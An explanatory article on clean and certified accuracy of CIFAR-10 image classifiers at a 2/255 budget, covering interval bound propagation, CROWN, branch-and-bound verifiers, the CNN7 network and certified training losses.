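# Certified and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a 2/255 L-infinity budget, and the role of network size

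## What do clean and certified accuracy at 2/255 measure?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. Networks that classify ordinary photographs well often fail on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. Researchers measure resistance to such alterations either by attacking the network and counting how often the attack fails, or by proving mathematically that no alteration within a stated limit can change the network's answer for a given image. Only a proof rules out every attack within the limit, because a better attack might succeed where an earlier one failed.

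A standard test of provably robust networks uses CIFAR-10 images and lets every pixel value change by up to 2/255. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that the answer stays correct under every allowed change. Training that raises one usually lowers the other, so researchers compare networks on both.

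### The images and the allowed changes

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and keep 10,000 for testing. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

Image files store each of these numbers as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale 2/255 is about 0.0078, or two steps of the original scale. A red value of 120 may become anything from 118 to 122, and the other 3,071 values may each move just as far, independently of one another. In symbols, the set of allowed images around an image $x$ is

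$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad \|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|,$$

with $\varepsilon = 2/255$. The L-infinity norm in this formula is the largest change to any single value, which is why $\varepsilon$ is called the L-infinity budget. The literature speaks of a ball, although the set has the shape of a box with $x$ at its centre.

That box contains too many images to check one by one. Even counting only whole-number values, each of the 3,072 numbers has up to five options, which gives as many as 5^3072 images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. The definition also allows every fractional value in between.

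Papers differ slightly in how they treat pixel values at the ends of the scale, where a value of 0 cannot go down and a value of 255 cannot go up. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines the ball as containing only valid images, but uses the full box for its theorems. A proof for the full box also covers the valid images inside it.

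Researchers usually normalise an image before it enters the network by subtracting the dataset's mean from each value and dividing by the standard deviation, channel by channel. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the difference between $x$ and $x'$, but dividing by the standard deviation rescales it. The budget in normalised units is therefore $\varepsilon$ divided by the channel's standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.25, for example, a budget of 0.0078 becomes about 0.031 and still allows the same set of images. Code that applies 0.0078 directly to the normalised values would allow only a quarter of the intended change.

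### The logit margin

For every image the network computes ten scores, called logits, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The logit margin is the score of the correct class $y$ minus the best score among the other nine:

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{i \ne y} f_i(x').$$

A positive margin means a correct answer. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is 0.9. If some allowed alteration lowers the "cat" score to 3.4 and raises the "dog" score to 3.5, the margin becomes −0.1 and the network misclassifies the altered image.

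The network is robust on $x$ when the smallest margin anywhere in the ball is above zero:

$$\min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} m(x') > 0.$$

Some papers flip the sign and use the equivalent condition that the differences $f_i - f_y$ stay below zero. Computing the exact minimum margin is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. An attack searches the ball for a point with a negative margin. A verifier, the program that looks for a proof, typically computes a lower bound on the true minimum. If the bound is positive, the network is robust on the image. If it is negative, the network may still be robust on the image, because the true minimum can be higher than the bound.

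### Three accuracies and their order

Many papers also report AutoAttack accuracy, which lies between clean and certified accuracy. It is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after all the attacks in a standard set called AutoAttack have run.

For any one network and budget, clean accuracy is at least as high as AutoAttack accuracy, which is at least as high as certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the highest or ties because the ball includes the unaltered image, so a network that misclassifies that image is not robust on it. Certified accuracy cannot exceed AutoAttack accuracy because a valid proof covers every point that an attack could reach. The share of images on which the network really is robust lies between AutoAttack accuracy and certified accuracy.

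*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, June 2026) introduced AD-CERT, a method that trains a network to imitate an attack-resistant teacher while keeping the network easy to verify. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the resulting network has 79.21% clean accuracy, 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.08% certified accuracy. The test set has 10,000 images, so these percentages correspond to 7,921, 6,839 and 6,508 images.

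The network classifies 7,921 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Melis and colleagues count the other 2,079 as uncertified, even if the network's wrong answer is stable, because certified accuracy requires a correct answer. AutoAttack breaks 1,082 of the correctly classified images, leaving 6,839. Only these go to the verifiers, with an overall limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and the verifiers prove 6,508 of them robust. For the remaining 331, no attack succeeded and no proof finished, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 65.08% and 68.39%.

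Another comparison in the same paper lists a network with the same 79.21% clean accuracy, 68.38% AutoAttack accuracy and 65.20% certified accuracy, which would mean 12 more certified images. If this is the same network, the difference probably comes from a second verification run, because a proof that finishes just inside the time limit on one machine can overrun it on another. For that reason alone, differences of a tenth of a point between papers should not carry much weight.

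The undecided group can also be far smaller. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a library and benchmark that retrains the main methods under common conditions, includes a network trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), the method of computing bounds that requires the least computation. The network reaches 56.10% accuracy under attack and 55.99% certified accuracy, so only 11 images are undecided. This narrow gap means that its robustness is measured precisely, not that it is high. For such networks, *CTBENCH* replaces AutoAttack with a gradient-based attack plus the verifier's own search for counterexamples, which also gives an upper bound on certified accuracy. The network's clean accuracy is 67.49%, almost 12 points below that of the AD-CERT network.

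The AD-CERT network learned from a teacher network with the same layout, which was trained only on attacks, with no bounds in the loss. The teacher scores 88.67% clean and 72.41% under AutoAttack, both higher than its student. Its certified accuracy is approximately zero, estimated from the first ten test images, none of which the verifier could prove within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images is a small sample, but the contrast with the student's 6,508 proofs is large. The teacher may well be robust on most of the images that survive AutoAttack, but current verifiers cannot prove it within that time limit. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the network, the verifier and the time allowed, and a low value can mean either that the network is fragile or that it is hard to analyse.

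The guarantee covers changes of up to 2/255 per value, but not rotations, blur or larger edits. It also applies to each image separately, so a new photograph would need its own proof. The 65.08% is an estimate of how often such a proof would succeed on similar new photographs.

### The standard network, CNN7

Most results of this kind since 2021 use a single network design, CNN7, so differences in score mostly reflect training and verification. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) calls CNN7 the de facto standard and attributes it to 2021 work by Shi and colleagues. CNN7 is a convolutional network, so its early layers slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position.

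CNN7 has five convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters, followed by two linear layers, in which every neuron connects to every input. The third layer moves its filters two positions at a time (a stride of 2), which shrinks the 32 by 32 grid to 16 by 16. Every layer but the last is followed by batch normalisation, which rescales each channel with two learned numbers, and a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

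We can calculate the parameter count from the layer sizes that Kaulen and colleagues list, on the usual assumption that every filter and neuron has a bias term. The second layer, for instance, has 64 filters, each spanning 3 × 3 positions in 64 input channels. It therefore has 36,864 weights, 64 biases and 128 normalisation parameters, for a total of 37,056.

| Layer | Output size | ReLUs | Parameters |
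|---|---|---:|---:|
| Convolution, 64 filters | 32 × 32 × 64 | 65,536 | 1,920 |
| Convolution, 64 filters | 32 × 32 × 64 | 65,536 | 37,056 |
| Convolution, 128 filters, stride 2 | 16 × 16 × 128 | 32,768 | 74,112 |
| Convolution, 128 filters | 16 × 16 × 128 | 32,768 | 147,840 |
| Convolution, 128 filters | 16 × 16 × 128 | 32,768 | 147,840 |
| Linear, 512 neurons | 512 | 512 | 16,778,752 |
| Linear, 10 neurons | 10 | 0 | 5,130 |
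| Total | | 229,888 | 17,192,650 |

CNN7 has about 17.2 million parameters. The first linear layer holds 97.6% of them because it connects all 32,768 outputs of the last convolution to 512 neurons. The five convolutional layers together hold only 2.4% of the parameters but contain nearly all of the ReLUs, which make verification hard because each one may switch between zero and non-zero somewhere within the ball. "Network size" can therefore mean either the number of parameters or the number of ReLUs. Removing half of the 512 neurons would cut the parameter count almost in half but barely change the number of ReLUs. The narrow and wide variants of CNN7, which halve or double the filters in each convolution, change both.

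### Comparing pairs of scores

With two scores per network, "better" needs a definition. One result Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and strictly better on at least one. Take three invented networks:

- A has 80% clean and 62% certified accuracy.
- B has 78% clean and 64% certified accuracy.
- C has 78% clean and 63% certified accuracy.

B dominates C because they tie on clean accuracy and B has higher certified accuracy. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because each is ahead on one score, and the same is true of A and B. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result dominates, in this case A and B. Someone who cares mostly about ordinary images would pick A, and someone who needs as many guarantees as possible would pick B. A and B tie at 142 if their two scores are added, but adding them assumes that a point of clean accuracy is worth as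 much as a point of certified accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare training methods by their whole fronts, because a method that looks worse at one setting may be better at another. A front also depends on which results are compared, so C would be on it if nobody had trained B.

### Why 2/255 and 8/255 are separate problems

CIFAR-10 has a second common budget, 8/255, which allows four times as much change per value, and results there follow a different pattern. In Mao and colleagues' CTBENCH runs, five of the six certified training methods reach certified accuracies between 35.11% and 35.41% at 8/255, and the sixth reaches 32.59%. At 2/255 the same six methods range from 55.99% to 64.41%. MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack-based loss with an IBP loss, beats plain IBP by 8.42 points at the smaller budget and by 0.13 at the larger one. AD-CERT reaches only 35.84%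 at 8/255, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled. These are all ReLU networks. SortNet, which is built so that its outputs never change by more than its inputs do, reaches 40.39% at 8/255 but only 56.94% at 2/255, well behind the better ReLU networks. The difference between budgets may be partly due to how strongly training constrains a network to make IBP's bounds accurate. Mao and colleagues found that less constrained networks always had higher certified accuracy at small budgets, but the relation was much less clear at large ones. A change to training or network size that helps at 2/255 may therefore do nothing at 8/255.

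## How is robustness proved, and how much does the verifier add to the score?

The verifiers left 331 of the AD-CERT network's test images undecided, and more computing time would settle some of them. To save time, verifiers start with fast, loose bounds and run longer only on the images where those bounds fail. The extra computing time can raise a network's certified accuracy by more than ten points.

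### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU is either on, passing its input along, or off, outputting zero. If we fix the state of every ReLU, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, quickly finds the smallest margin. The difficulty is that if $k$ ReLUs can switch within the ball, there are up to $2^k$ combinations of states. If all 229,888 ReLUs in CNN7 could switch, that number would have about 69,000 digits.

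A clever algorithm might avoid going through the patterns, but probably not in every case. Kaulen and colleagues cite proofs by Katz and colleagues (2017) and by Sälzer and Lange (2021) that the problem is NP-complete. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. Here the question is whether the ball contains a counterexample, meaning a point where the margin is zero or less, and running the network on a proposed point checks it. If there is no counterexample, the network is robust on that ball. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

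We can see the hardness by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Take a formula such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)", where the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every bracket is true. Finding such a choice for long formulas is a classic NP-complete problem. The network represents it as follows:

- Each letter becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes $1 - c$.
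- The first bracket becomes $\text{ReLU}(1 - a - b - (1 - c))$. This is 0 if at least one of the three parts is true and 1 if all are false.
- Setting every input to one half would satisfy every bracket without choosing anything. To rule this out, the network adds $a - \text{ReLU}(2a - 1)$ for each letter, which is 0 when the input is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

The margin is the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it reaches zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the smallest margin is above zero would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, even though this network has only one hidden layer.

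NP-completeness concerns the worst case, in which the running time of exact verifiers grows exponentially with network size, as De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. A particular network can still be easy to verify, and certified training tries to produce such networks.

### Interval bound propagation

IBP computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer, instead of finding the exact minimum. Each range has a centre $c$ and a radius $r$, which is half the width. At the input, the centre is the original image and the radius is $\varepsilon$ for every value.

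Convolutions, linear layers and (once training is over) batch normalisation are all affine, which means that they multiply their inputs by fixed weights $W$ and add constants $b$. IBP takes a range through an affine layer with

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Suppose a neuron computes $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$, with $x_1$ centred at 0.3, $x_2$ centred at 0.6 and both radii equal to 0.1. The new centre is 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.5. The new radius is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the neuron's value lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The absolute values are necessary because the worst case for this neuron moves $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite directions.

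A ReLU isn't affine, so IBP sends the two ends of the range through it separately:

$$l = \max(0, c - r), \qquad u = \max(0, c + r).$$

The next layer starts from the centre $(l + u)/2$ and the radius $(u - l)/2$. For example, a range from −0.4 to 0.6 becomes 0 to 0.6, with centre 0.3 and radius 0.3.

At the last layer, IBP needs a lower bound on the margin. Bounding the two class scores separately and then subtracting gives a looser bound than merging the subtraction into the layer first, as De Palma's formulas do. For example, if a neuron between 0 and 1 has weight 3 for the correct class and weight 2 for another, separate bounds give a worst difference of 0 − 2 = −2. Merging first leaves a single weight of 1 and a worst difference of 0.

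IBP requires little more computation than running the network twice, but it treats neurons as if they could all take their worst values at once. A network with one input shows the problem. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

$$m(x) = 1.5 - \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

At any $x$, at most one of the two ReLUs is on, so their sum is the absolute value of $x$. The true minimum is therefore 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, at either end of the range, and the network is robust. IBP bounds $x$ and $-x$ separately between −1 and 1, so both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 1. Its lower bound is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the proof fails. The network could reach that bound only if $x$ were 1 and −1 at the same time.

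### Linear bounds with CROWN

CROWN keeps track of how neurons depend on the input. Instead of a range of numbers, it encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l},$$

for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU's graph. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is already linear and CROWN uses it exactly.

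CROWN works backwards from the margin. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line, since both choices can only lower the margin. Repeating this for every layer leaves a linear function of the input, $a \cdot x' + d$, that never exceeds the margin within the ball. The smallest value of this function over the ball is $a \cdot x + d - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$. The lines depend on the ranges $l$ and $u$ for every ReLU, so CROWN first has to bound the earlier layers. A faster variant, CROWN-IBP, takes those ranges from IBP.

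In the one-input example, both ReLUs have negative weights and inputs between −1 and 1. The upper lines are

$$\text{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{x + 1}{2}, \qquad \text{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{1 - x}{2}.$$

The $x$ terms cancel, so the two lines add up to 1. The margin is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is the true minimum. CROWN proves robustness here, where IBP could not.

The slope of the lower line can decide whether a proof succeeds. For example, the margin $0.3 + \text{ReLU}(x) - 0.5x$ has a true minimum of 0.3 on the same range. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −0.2, but a slope of 0.5 gives exactly 0.3. The alpha-CROWN method searches for good slopes with gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that raises the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without making the proof wrong.

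### Branch-and-bound

Even the best slopes sometimes fail. With $x$ between −1 and 1, the margin $0.1 + \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ never falls below 0.1, but the best lower bound from these lines is −0.15. To close such gaps, complete verifiers use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each case separately:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, the proof is finished.
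2. Otherwise, choose a ReLU that may be on or off, and create one case for each state.
3. Bound each case. Drop the cases with positive bounds and split the others again.
4. Stop when no cases remain, when a real counterexample turns up or when time runs out.

In the example that IBP failed to prove, splitting on the sign of $x$ is enough. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, $-x$ is never positive, so the second ReLU outputs 0 and IBP gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the bound is again 0.5. Both bounds are positive, so even IBP, the loosest method, proves the network robust, and its bound equals the exact minimum.

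Each split makes one more ReLU linear. Once all of them are linear, linear programming gives an exact answer, so the method would settle every image given enough time. But the number of cases can double with each split. Twenty splits along every branch make about a million cases, and forty make about a trillion.

In a deep network, a split that fixes a fourth-layer ReLU to "on" requires its input $z$ to be at least zero. Because $z$ is a complicated function of the image, this constraint doesn't simply shrink the box of inputs. Beta-CROWN applies the constraint by subtracting $\beta z$ from the margin, with $\beta \ge 0$, and then bounding the result over the full ball. Where $z$ is at least zero, the subtraction never raises the margin, so the bound stays valid for the "on" case. Where $z$ is negative, the subtraction raises the margin, which can keep these excluded points from making the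 bound too low.

Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier behind most of the recent scores in this field, combines these parts. According to its developers' description, reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), it computes linear bounds on a graphics processor (GPU), optimises the slopes, adds the constraints from each split, and tightens the bounds further with cutting planes. These are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values.

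### How many points the verifier adds

At 2/255, the original MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 51.35% with incomplete verification and 63.24% with complete verification on the same 10,000 test images. Branch-and-bound therefore proved 1,189 images robust that the faster incomplete methods could not. At 8/255, the same method's scores are 34.64% and 35.44%, a difference of 80 images. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 also took the most verification time among the main benchmarks of Kaulen and colleagues, who attribute this to complete verifiers having the most to add there.

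SABR, which trains with IBP bounds on a small box around an attacked image, seems to depend on the verifier at least as much. Kaulen and colleagues retrained it with the published settings and certified 46.29% of images with CROWN, while the original publication reports 62.84% with complete verification. The two networks were trained separately, which may explain part of the 16.55-point difference, although their clean accuracies are close (79.66% retrained, 79.24% original).

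Attacks on the retrained networks give a cleaner comparison, because no verifier can certify an image that an attack has broken. Subtracting the CROWN score from the accuracy under attack gives the most that a complete verifier could add to each network:

| Retrained network | Certified by CROWN | Accuracy under attack | Most a complete verifier could add |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% | 4.29 points |
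| SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% | 17.77 points |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% | 18.67 points |

With CROWN alone, the plain IBP network has the highest certified accuracy of the three. But no verifier could raise it above 57.50%, and the published networks from the other two methods exceed 62% with branch-and-bound, so a comparison based on incomplete verification would have reversed the ranking.

The same problem affects the choice of training settings. Kaulen and colleagues selected settings by their incomplete scores because running a complete verifier on every candidate would have taken too long. They checked how well the incomplete and complete scores agreed on the selected networks, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relation. At 2/255, the correlation was 0.74 for IBP, 0.67 for SABR and only 0.33 for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, it was at least 0.84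 for every method. Each correlation is based on about ten networks that had already passed the selection, and the correlation over all candidates may well be higher. Still, a search guided by CROWN could easily miss the best MTL-IBP network at 2/255.

De Palma found a related effect in CC-Dist, a method in which a network learns from an adversarially trained teacher. Increasing the teacher's influence raised certified accuracy up to a point and then lowered it. That peak came at a lower level of influence with IBP and CROWN than with branch-and-bound. The best training settings therefore depend on the verifier.

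### Tools and time limits

De Palma verifies networks with OVAL, another branch-and-bound program, and allows at most 600 seconds per image. Kaulen et al. and Melis et al. use alpha-beta-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and some earlier papers used a third program, MN-BaB. The first two setups may be more similar than they seem, because De Palma configures OVAL to use the bounds from alpha-beta-CROWN. The programs can still differ in which ReLUs they split first and how many cases they process per second. If everything else stays the same, a longer limit can only add proofs, so the 600-second scores are, if anything, slightly low in comparison.

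Kaulen and colleagues say that careful tuning of alpha-beta-CROWN is crucial for strong results, but they kept its standard configuration to avoid favouring any training method. So their certified accuracies are probably a little lower than a specialist could get from the same networks.

Verification at this scale is slow. The MTL-IBP networks took an average of 47.35 seconds per image, so verifying one network on the whole test set takes about 131 hours, or five and a half days, on one H100 GPU. The plain IBP networks took 7.39 seconds per image. Verifying the ten selected MTL-IBP networks took more than five times as long as the 237 hours it took Kaulen and colleagues to find their settings.

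Most of that time goes to a small number of images. Kaulen and colleagues examined what would happen with a limit of 100 seconds instead of 1,000:

| Method | Hours at 1,000 seconds | Hours at 100 seconds | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MTL-IBP | 1,311 | 208 | 6.3 times |
| SABR | 1,585 | 227 | 7.0 times |

They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but their own figures give a factor of six to seven. Each image that needs more than 100 seconds takes exactly 100 seconds in the shorter run and up to 900 seconds more in the longer one. Based on the MTL-IBP figures, between 4.4% and 7.5% of images must have been undecided after 100 seconds. The additional time spent on them accounts for 84% of the total.

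Kaulen and colleagues report that the shorter limit preserved the Pareto fronts. In their appendix, they say more cautiously that 100 seconds is enough to recover most of the networks on the fronts, and that certified accuracies still rise with longer limits. They recommend short limits for choosing networks and long ones for final results, although a short limit may favour small networks when sizes differ. They also argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than keep extending the limits to gain a few more proofs.

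### How good current verifiers are

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. It gets no bonus for finishing before the time limit.

Alpha-beta-CROWN won VNN-COMP in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It won again in 2026 against twelve other tools. A newcomer, vibecheck, came second; its team built it over two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. PyRAT came third again and NeuralSAT fourth.

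The 2026 competition also included a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the question. It came ninth of thirteen, ahead of several tools that use branch-and-bound. That result is weak evidence about CIFAR-10 at 2/255, because the rankings combine many kinds of problem, including aircraft collision avoidance and power grids. A 2026 benchmark named "challenging_certified_training_2026" is more relevant. It has six networks and 60 verification problems, with an average time limit of six minutes per problem. Both competition reports still call neural network verification "an open problem".

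Rounding also complicates verification, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while computers round every result. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another returned a counterexample, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed inputs. A counterexample whose output met the conditions only to within 0.0001 still earned points but could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results extremely close to the boundary can still change with how the computation is done. This may affect proofs whose bound is barely above zero, but not those whose bound is well above it.

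### Why adversarially trained networks score near zero

The teacher of Melis and colleagues had no proofs in ten images, and a teacher trained by De Palma also had very few. De Palma trained this CNN7 network for 2/255 only on attacked images, with a penalty on large weights. It has 88.23% clean accuracy and 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but OVAL certified only six of the first 500 test images (1.2%). With the same layout and time limit, the CC-Dist student reached 322 images (64.4%).

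De Palma's larger sample is also much stronger evidence than ten failures in a row. It gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 2.6% for that teacher's certified accuracy, whereas even a network with 25% certified accuracy would produce ten failures in a row about once in eighteen tries.

Adversarial training computes the loss at one attacked version of each image, which gives a lower bound on the worst loss within the perturbation budget. That loss doesn't depend on how loose a verifier's bounds are, so minimizing it doesn't directly tighten them. Certified training includes the bounds in the loss, where looser bounds produce a higher loss, so minimizing the loss also tightens the bounds.

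Loose bounds in one layer also loosen the bounds in later layers. A wider range for a ReLU's input is more likely to include both positive and negative values, in which case the verifier has to treat the ReLU as possibly on or off. The resulting error widens the ranges in the next layer, so more ReLUs there could be either on or off. Branch-and-bound can remove this uncertainty only one split at a time. If a proof needed 40 splits along every branch, it would have about a trillion cases, and a verifier that handled a million cases per second would need almost 13 days for a single image.

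Adversarially trained networks can score well above zero, however. On TinyImageNet, which has 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes, De Palma's adversarially trained teacher reached 17.4% certified accuracy at a budget of 1/255, again on the first 500 images. On the larger ImageNet dataset, with images reduced to the same size, the teacher for the same budget scored 0.0%, so a small budget alone does not make an adversarially trained network verifiable.

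## How do training methods set the balance between the two accuracies?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on the training images. Ideally, the loss would be computed on the most damaging allowed alteration of each image, but computing this worst-case loss exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training underestimates it, and early certified training overestimated it. Most recent methods mix the two estimates, and the proportions largely determine how much clean accuracy a network gives up for certified accuracy.

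### The ideal loss and its two estimates

Image classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss. If $z_i = f_y - f_i$ is the lead of the correct class $y$ over class $i$, the loss on one image is

$$\ell(z) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-z_i}\Big).$$

With two classes, the only lead is the margin. A margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, and a margin of −20 gives a loss of almost exactly 20. As the margin grows, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it.

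Robust training looks for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \ell\big(z(x')\big)\Big].$$

Kaulen and colleagues credit this min-max formulation to Madry and colleagues (2018). The inner maximum finds the most damaging alteration of each image, and the outer minimum finds the weights that do best against those alterations.

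Adversarial training estimates the inner maximum with an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the ball and moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any value outside the ball back to the edge, and repeats. The loss at the final point $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the lower bound on the maximum, $L_{\text{adv}} = \ell(z(x_{\text{adv}}))$.

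IBP provides an upper bound. It computes a guaranteed minimum $\underline{z}_i$ for each lead, and cross-entropy falls as the leads grow, so $L_{\text{IBP}} = \ell(\underline{z})$ is at least as high as the worst-case loss. Together,

$$L_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \ell\big(z(x')\big) \;\le\; L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

### Training on bounds alone

Gowal and colleagues, who developed IBP training in 2018, combined the upper bound with the loss on the unaltered image:

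$$\kappa\,\ell\big(z(x)\big) + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Training is ordinary when $\kappa$ is 1 and uses only the bounds when $\kappa$ is 0. In the original recipe, $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 0 while the training budget rises from zero to $\varepsilon$ over hundreds of epochs (passes through the training images), a slow rise that keeps training stable. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule by choosing initial weights that keep IBP's ranges from growing too fast, and by adding batch normalisation and an extra penalty during the rise. De Palma trains for 160 epochs at 2/255, starting with one epoch on unaltered images, followed by 80 in which the budget rises.

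If the final value of $\kappa$ is above zero, clean images keep some weight until training ends. Kaulen and colleagues let their search choose both the initial and final values, although other researchers had considered the transition between them unnecessary.

Mao and colleagues found an implementation error that prevented this kind of mixing of clean and robust losses. During training, batch normalisation uses averages over a batch of images. Existing code often computed the clean loss with one set of averages and the robust loss with another, so the two losses came from slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues' library uses the same set for both.

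CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces part of the IBP bound with a tighter one:

$$\kappa\,\ell\big(z(x)\big) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\beta\,\underline{z}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}} + (1-\beta)\,\underline{z}_{\text{IBP}}\big).$$

Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0 as the budget rises moves training from the tighter bounds to plain IBP. The tighter bounds take more computation because CROWN propagates bounds backwards separately for each class. A later version bounds the loss directly, which reduces that computation by a factor equal to the number of classes, ten for CIFAR-10.

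### Why looser bounds train better

Mao and colleagues report that more precise bounds often produce worse networks, which is a reason to finish training on IBP even though CROWN can prove robustness where IBP fails. They cite a 2022 study by Jovanović and colleagues, which attributed the worse results to discontinuity and high sensitivity in the bounds. A bound is discontinuous if a tiny change in a weight can make it jump, and highly sensitive if small changes in the weights affect it strongly.

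A small example shows how a jump can mislead training. The standard version of CROWN does not search for the best lower line under a ReLU. It uses a slope of 1 if the ReLU's input range reaches further above zero than below, and a slope of 0 otherwise. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

$$m(x) = 0.3 + \text{ReLU}(x + b),$$

where training can adjust $b$. For any $b$ up to 1, the true minimum is 0.3.

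- If $b$ is just below zero, CROWN uses slope 0. It replaces the ReLU with 0 and gets the exact bound of 0.3.
- If $b$ is just above zero, CROWN uses slope 1. It replaces the ReLU with $x + b$ and gets a bound of $-0.7 + b$.

In a two-class problem, the loss therefore jumps from 0.55 to 1.10 as $b$ crosses zero, although the network has hardly changed. At $b = 0.01$, CROWN's bound is $-0.7 + b$, which improves as $b$ rises, so the gradient leads training to increase $b$. The bound would not return to 0.3 until $b$ reached 1, whereas lowering $b$ by slightly more than 0.01 would restore it at once. IBP's bound is 0.3 on both sides of zero, so its loss does not jump. IBP's bound is also at least as tight as CROWN's here, which is unusual, but CROWN's change of slope can also cause jumps in networks where CROWN's bounds are tighter.

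IBP training also makes IBP's own bounds tighter. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained with IBP lose less precision as ranges pass through the layers, while other training methods do not have this effect. IBP's bounds are therefore very loose on an arbitrary network but can be fairly accurate on one trained with IBP. However, this training strongly constrains the weights, which lowers clean accuracy.

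Balauca and colleagues tried to remove the jumps in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2025). Gaussian smoothing replaces the loss at one set of weights with its average over nearby weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta + \delta)\big].$$

Here $\delta$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging turns a jump into a slope that gradient descent can follow. In the example, the unsmoothed loss at $b = 0.01$ falls by about 0.67 per unit increase in $b$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, almost half of the noisy copies of $b$ are below zero, where the loss is low. The smoothed loss rises by about 1.8 per unit increase in $b$, so training now lowers $b$, as it should.

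Balauca and colleagues found that smoothing made tight relaxations usable for training. This supports the view that jumps and sensitivity, rather than tightness itself, make these relaxations hard to train with. De Palma also cites work suggesting that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more than IBP-trained ones. However, smoothing takes more computation, because estimating the average requires evaluating the loss for many noisy copies of the weights. In 2025, Mao and colleagues still considered IBP the most effective bound for training.

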